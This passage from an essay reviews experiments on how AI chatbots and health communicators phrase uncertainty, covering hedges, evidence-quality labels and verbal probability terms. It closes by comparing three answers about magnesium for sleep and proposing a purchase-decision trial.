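| Some with "I'm not sure, but" | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Some with "It's not clear, but" | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI answers | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

Only the first-person hedge improved overall accuracy significantly. Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate which answers were wrong. The first-person hedge probably helped by making people check the answers, since they reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of the others. The group without AI did best partly because the AI was no more accurate than a coin toss, which is not true of current chatbots.

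The two hedges also led people to explain the doubt differently. People who saw "I'm not sure" were more likely to blame the system's limitations (20.7% against 7.4%). Those who saw "It's not clear" more often thought that the sources conflicted or the question was hard (51.5% against 41.3%). For magnesium, the second explanation is correct. "I'm not sure" may get more attention, but it can suggest that the model failed to look something up. With "the trials disagree", readers learn the actual reason for the doubt. Every question in this experiment had a settled answer, so the experiment can't show which hedge works better when the science is unsettled.

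Misplaced hedges can lead people to reject correct answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept a model's contributions to a shared task. When researchers hedged every incorrect contribution and no correct ones, acceptance of the incorrect ones fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of the correct ones barely changed. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty were right only 69% of the time. They cut acceptance of the correct contributions they flagged from 87% to 49% and had no statistically significant effect on acceptance of the errors they flagged. A health chatbot that misplaced hedges in this way might discourage people from using treatments that work.

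Showing uncertainty in more detail doesn't reliably help either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Some saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, some for each step of the reasoning and some for each word. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Scoring each step reduced how often people opened the linked sources to 32%, from 56% with no scores, perhaps because the scores felt like a substitute for checking. None of the displays made people's answers significantly more accurate.

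### Labels for the evidence itself

In *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) tested statements about how good the evidence is, rather than whether an answer is correct. In two experiments, they showed 2,140 Americans a graphic in which eye protection cut the chance of covid-19 infection or transmission from 16% to 5.5%. Some versions labelled the evidence high quality and others low quality. The second experiment also included a version with no label.

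On a seven-point scale, people rated the information's trustworthiness at 4.68 with the "high" label, 4.48 with no label and 4.07 with the "low" label. The first two ratings did not differ significantly. People thus seem to treat unlabeled evidence much as if it were good, so leaving a caveat out of a model's answer can make weak evidence seem stronger than it is.

The "low" label also reduced how effective people thought eye protection was, from 4.45 with no label to 4.11. Some reduction is reasonable, since people should give less weight to an unreliable estimate. The drop was too small to suggest that most people took "low quality" to mean "doesn't work", which was one of the worries about GRADE's terms.

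In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) compared GRADE's language with everyday language. They analysed responses from 995 people in the United States and Norway who had read about a trial of wearing glasses to avoid covid-19. The correct reading of the evidence on benefit was "mixed but more unsure than sure".

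| Statement about certainty | Correct in the United States | Correct in Norway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 42% |
| GRADE language | 33% | 42% |
| Plain language | 37% | 53% |

When results from both countries were combined, plain language improved understanding, but the result for GRADE language was inconclusive. Even with plain language, about half of the Norwegians and most of the Americans chose the wrong interpretation. These figures are for summaries without a margin of error. Adding one to the plain-language summary made the evidence seem weaker than it was, and 73% of the people who saw a margin of error misunderstood it.

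### How people interpret "likely"

One reader may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%, according to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. People in the studies pooled by *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* took "rare" to mean a 10% risk on average, but European drug leaflets use it for a risk of at most 1 in 1,000.

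Readers also often misinterpret the climate panel's defined probability terms. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarises experiments by Budescu and colleagues in which readers' estimates leaned towards the middle, so they took high probabilities to be lower than intended and low ones to be higher. Giving readers the table of definitions helped only slightly.

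Readers understand the words better when the numbers appear beside them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested 924 people on a similar scale used by US intelligence agencies. When the text gave the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", people's interpretations matched the official meaning 66% of the time, compared with 32% without numbers.

Wording conveys relative confidence fairly well. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people assigned numbers to 14 expressions of uncertainty, and on average they gave higher numbers to the more confident ones. A typical reader can therefore learn from graded wording that one treatment has better support than another, even if the wording can't convey how much better.

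### Whether doubt lowers trust or goes unnoticed

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a worry among some researchers and communicators that admitting uncertainty will undermine trust. The "low" label in the work of Schneider and colleagues did lower trust in the information, but the label is meant to make readers trust weak evidence less. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) state their conclusion in their paper's title, *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*.

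Kim and colleagues found little sign, within a single session, that hedging some answers made people distrust the same system's other answers. People who had seen first-person hedges rated their confidence in the system's unhedged answers at 3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.95 among people who had seen no hedges. But those who had seen first-person hedges were less keen to use the system again (2.91 against 3.25), which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid such hedges. The impersonal hedge did not make people less keen to use the system again.

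General warnings about AI apply equally to every answer, so they don't help people identify which answers to doubt. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed some of their 500 participants cards explaining the risks of using language models. Compared with a standard disclaimer, the cards lowered trust in the models for health information by 0.45 standard deviations but did not make people surer about when to rely on them.

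The other complaint is that readers ignore hedges. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, hedging had a real but small effect. People gave the AI's wrong answer about 48% of the time when it began with a first-person hedge, and the same group did so 56% of the time when it was unhedged. Readers also judge advice by what they already believe. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India compared two chatbots that differed only in the treatment they recommended. One participant knew that zinc was a treatment for diarrhoea but accepted the other bot's advice because it "seems smarter".

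### The three magnesium answers compared

In the graded answer about magnesium, the plainly worded reason for doubt ("the trials were small and short") is probably more useful to most readers than the label "low certainty". The two uses of "may" are the weakest part, because people disagree about what such words mean and some find them uninformative.

The probability answer avoids that problem by giving 60% for a slight benefit and 15% for a noticeable one. However, its sentence about how far a new trial could move the 60% might confuse people in the same way as a margin of error. The phrases "I think" and "my own estimates" could also lead readers to blame the model for doubt that comes from the trials. A precise number can also mislead if it is wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks.

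The decision-based answer has the least direct evidence, because none of these experiments tested a recommendation combined with an admission of doubt. But it might solve a problem that Holst and colleagues found. In Norway, the plain-language statement cut the share of people who would probably wear or recommend glasses during a surge of covid-19 from 23% to about 4–9%, depending on whether the summary also gave a margin of error. Across the two countries, the statement also made the decision feel harder. Glasses are cheap and nearly harmless, so even a small chance of benefit could justify wearing them. People may therefore have made a worse choice despite understanding the evidence better. Adding "it's reasonable to try" might prevent that, or it might make them overlook the doubt.

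### A trial that measures decisions

A trial could test this by giving $30 each to people who sleep badly and people about to take a long flight. Participants would ask a chatbot about magnesium for sleep or compression stockings for preventing blood clots, then decide whether to buy the product for $10 or keep the money. The evidence is weak for magnesium and strong for the stockings.

Each person would get one of four answers at random, either an unqualified one or one written according to one of the three views. The main result would be the gap between the share who bought stockings and the share who bought magnesium. If careful wording works, the gap should be wider than with the unqualified answer. People may dislike stockings for other reasons, but that should affect all four groups of travellers about equally. Detecting a 10-point difference in the gap between two kinds of answer would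 take roughly 700 people in each of the eight groups, or 5,600 in all.

Judging by the gap alone would be unfair to the decision-based view, which holds that some people should buy magnesium despite the weak evidence. So before the chatbot answered, the researchers would ask the poor sleepers how much a month of slightly better sleep was worth to them and whether they had kidney disease. After a good answer, purchases should match those replies more closely. Staff would record any order from someone with kidney disease but not send the capsules.

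The researchers would also ask everyone how strong they thought the evidence was, to see whether people who understood it chose differently. After three months, they would check whether people who had noticed no benefit from magnesium were still buying it. They should also collect medical records, with permission, because a chatbot's answer can affect what a doctor does. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), giving patients a chatbot led physicians to prescribe less medication and order more tests, especially physicians who were open to what patients had learned for themselves. An answer about magnesium might likewise change how many people are prescribed sleeping pills.
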